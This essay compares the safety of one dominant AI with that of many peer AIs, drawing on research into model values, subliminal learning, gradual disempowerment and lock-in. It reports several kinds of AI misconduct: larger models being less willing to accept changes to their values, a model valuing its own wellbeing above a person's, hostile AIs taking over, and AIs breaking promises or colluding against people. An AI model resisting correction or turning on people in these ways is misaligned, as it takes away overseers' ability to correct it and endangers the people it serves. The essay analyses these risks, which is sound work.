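If each AI has a 10% chance of being an ally to people, twenty independent AIs are much safer than one dominant AI when people need only one ally, but more dangerous when they need five. If the twenty AIs share aims, people are less likely to have any ally but more likely to have several.

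The number of friendly AIs people need depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. In a population of twenty AIs, one friendly AI is enough if it can protect people from the other nineteen, but all twenty must be friendly if any hostile one can kill everyone. In the second case, a large population is dangerous even when developers are very good at building friendly AIs. If each AI independently has a 99% chance of being friendly, the chance that all twenty are friendly is only about 82%.

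The 10% figure may also be too high for the AI that wins. Suppose careful developers have an 18% chance of building a friendly AI and hasty ones have a 2% chance. With equal numbers of each, the average is 10%, but the chance is only 2% if a hasty developer wins the race. The blogger Beren similarly argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that when developers expect a single winner, they could lose everything if safety work slows them down. But one careful project with no rivals might do better than the average developer.

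### How alike would the AIs' aims be?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 language models by asking them to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. More capable models had more similar preferences, even across model families, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same data. Some preferences were troubling, such as GPT-4o valuing its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that would give them power through physical force, so it can be good for models to have similar aims. The models tested are now old, and their answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how an AI would act.

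Newer evidence suggests that each model family has distinct traits. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values became more tightly clustered over successive releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and that alignment training shifted them differently in different models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models' writing on 25 measures and found that, between 2024 and 2026, each model's writing became more uniform but no closer to that of other models. However, similar writing is only weak evidence of similar aims.

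AIs that descend from one another could also share traits through subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the number-sequence experiments to ten generations, starting from a small model that preferred owls. At each step, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers from the previous generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about animals, but the first copy did in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the model's default instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the preference.

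Real successors might not inherit traits this way. Every generation in the experiment started from the same model, and the researchers picked two of the three starting teachers because most of the output from those two was usable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that hidden transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though it can also happen between different models.

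Developers could also give unrelated AIs the same faults by using the same methods. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that alignment techniques may share blind spots, just as monitors can. Using AIs to do alignment research could make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. If rival developers rely on the same flawed research, their AIs could all go wrong together.

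The number of AIs therefore matters less than the number of independent attempts to make them friendly. If each of eight developers gave all its own AIs the same aims, the chance of at least one friendly group would be 57%. If the developers shared only three alignment methods, and each method worked or failed for everyone who used it, the chance would fall to 27%.

### What people gain from having several AIs

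With several AIs, people may be able to learn from the AIs' failures. Beren argues that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had had to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error, developers found methods that worked reasonably well. In a peer population, a first superintelligent AI with bad aims might do limited damage before better ones replaced it.

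Whether a peer population is safer depends on how often people survive a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a friendly AI, and people keep trying until they succeed or a failure becomes irreversible. They eventually succeed 53% of the time if one failure in ten is irreversible, but only 18% of the time if half are. Learning between attempts would improve both figures. People can also practise on weaker AIs before they build a dominant one, so peers have an advantage only if the last step to superintelligence brings problems that earlier systems did not reveal.

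A peer population also avoids relying on one organisation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that a single project would attract attackers and encourage ruthless people to compete for control of it. Outsiders would also have less chance to find its mistakes.

People might also hold the balance of power between rival AIs. In a comment under the post, a reader imagines two AIs that are both too powerful for people to defeat, but so evenly matched that human help could decide which one wins. If the AIs have 48% and 47% of the power and people have 5%, any two of the three outweigh the third. If the AIs have 55% and 40%, the stronger one outweighs the other AI and people combined. People can decide the outcome only if their share is larger than the gap between the two AIs.

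Beren expects AIs to form roughly equal coalitions against any leader, as players do in strategy games, which would help keep the gap small. But people's share of power would soon shrink. If the AIs' power doubled five times while people's stayed the same, a 5% share would fall to less than 0.2%. The AIs might also prefer to make a deal with each other rather than with people, and an AI that won with people's help might not keep its promises to them.

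### War and competition

A peer population carries a risk of war between equals that a single dominant system does not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders, even if many of the AIs are friendly. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes an unintended "flash war" in which two countries use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and one system malfunctions. Having people make the final decision does not help if they are under orders to retaliate and the AI gives them false information.

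Competition could also favour AIs that care less about people, as it can favour other selfish traits. How quickly depends on how much it costs to help people. Suppose two equally rich groups of AIs each earn 20% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other gives 5% of its earnings to people. After a century, the generous group still has 30% of their combined wealth. If it gave away half its earnings, it would have less than 0.02%. Friendly AIs can therefore survive a lot of competition if people are cheap to support.

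Friendly AIs may also change their minds as they learn from one another. Beren points out that even random changes would mostly make them less aligned with people.

### Losing influence without an attack

People might also lose control even if no AI tries to take it. In one of Critch's stories, companies adopt AI managers because companies without them fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and become able to run without people. They still provide people with cheap goods, so governments and courts struggle to show that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. Industry eventually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

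Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the result hardly depends on who carries out each step. In the story, people lose control whether AI replaces managers or engineers first. Making one AI safer or closing one company would leave the competitive pressure on all the others. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on reducing that pressure and helping competitors cooperate.

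One objection is that an AI that really served its shareholders would not let them run out of oxygen. Critch answers that boards may tell their AIs to stop consulting them because consultation slows the company down. Each board might prefer that every company slow down, yet fail to reach a deal with the others. This is a real problem, but capable AIs that care about their owners should be good at negotiating such a deal. Another reader objects that the stories depend on very efficient markets, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against them.

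*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might not be able to fix the problem through how they vote or what they buy. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence even if they keep their formal rights. States funded by oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens' support.

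These changes can reinforce each other. Governments could tax AI companies and share the money, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer relied on their taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first become richer while their influence shrinks, and in the worst case could no longer afford land, energy or food. They suggest tracking warning signs such as labour's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

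This could happen even if each AI does what its owner wants. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted. A crisis or a political backlash could give people a chance to change course while they still have influence.

Gradual disempowerment is also only partly an argument for a dominant system. One system could stop the competition that pushes people out, but it would need people even less than rival companies and states would, so people would be better off only if it cared about them.

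### One good system, or one permanent mistake

A dominant system that did care about people could solve most of these problems. It could prevent wars, stop developers from racing, and guarantee everyone an income however little their work was worth. People would not have to negotiate with AIs that had different goals.

A dominant system with good aims might also keep them for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, argues that AIs could run an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution could store copies of its goals in many places and use error correction to repair damage. When it faced a new kind of decision, it could restart an AI in its original state and ask what that AI would do. It could also have many slightly different AIs vote, so that random changes in a few of them would not affect the result.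 If the institution controlled most of the world's economic and military power, it could stop anyone from building a rival.

This argument concerns what is possible, and it assumes that developers can reliably align AI. The same methods would preserve mistakes too. For example, an institution that had perfectly preserved the dominant values of 1700 would still permit slavery. Voting among the AIs removes errors that differ between them, but not an error that the founders gave them all.

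The founders could let later generations change the goals, but then good goals could also get worse. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that an extremely cautious institution might ban any philosophical thinking that could change its values, which would prevent it from discovering its mistakes. An AI might resist correction too. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their values, although it did not show that they would act to prevent those changes.

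Peers can also make permanent mistakes. If independent groups settle different parts of space and can no longer coordinate, nobody can later impose a common rule on all of them. *AGI and Lock-in* counts this as a form of lock-in. But the groups might make different mistakes, so one bad set of values would be less likely to govern everything.

### What would change the answer

A simple comparison shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let *a* be the chance that a dominant AI is friendly and *m* the chance that a peer population contains enough friendly AIs to protect people. Peers also face a yearly chance *w* of a disaster such as a war. Assuming that a friendly dominant AI stays friendly, peers are safer over *T* years if

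*m*(1 − *w*)ᵀ > *a*

Over a century, this gives:

| Chance that one AI is friendly | Chance that people have enough allies | Yearly risk among peers | Chance that people stay safe among peers | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 0.5% | 53% | Peers |
| 10% | 32% | 2% | 4% | One system |
| 90% | About 100% | 0.5% | 61% | One system |
| 90% | About 100% | 0.05% | 95% | Peers |

In the first two rows, developers are bad at making AIs friendly. Peers are better if one ally is enough and the yearly risk of war is low, but worse if people need three allies and war is more likely. In the last two rows, developers are good at making AIs friendly, so a dominant system is much more likely to be safe, and peers are safer only if they keep a very stable peace. Progress in alignment can therefore strengthen the case for a single system.

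The choice also affects what people should do now. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend measures that make it harder for one AI to win, and say that anyone who thinks a single AI is safer should do the opposite. Beren notes that defences against a hostile AI also stop a friendly one from disabling dangerous rivals.

Someone who cannot choose between the two has a reason to prefer peers for now, because peers can still merge into one system later, while a dominant system may never allow rivals again. But the risk of disaster accumulates during the wait. Spending twenty years learning how to build a better single system adds about a 1% chance of disaster if the yearly risk is 0.05%, and 33% if the yearly risk is 2%.
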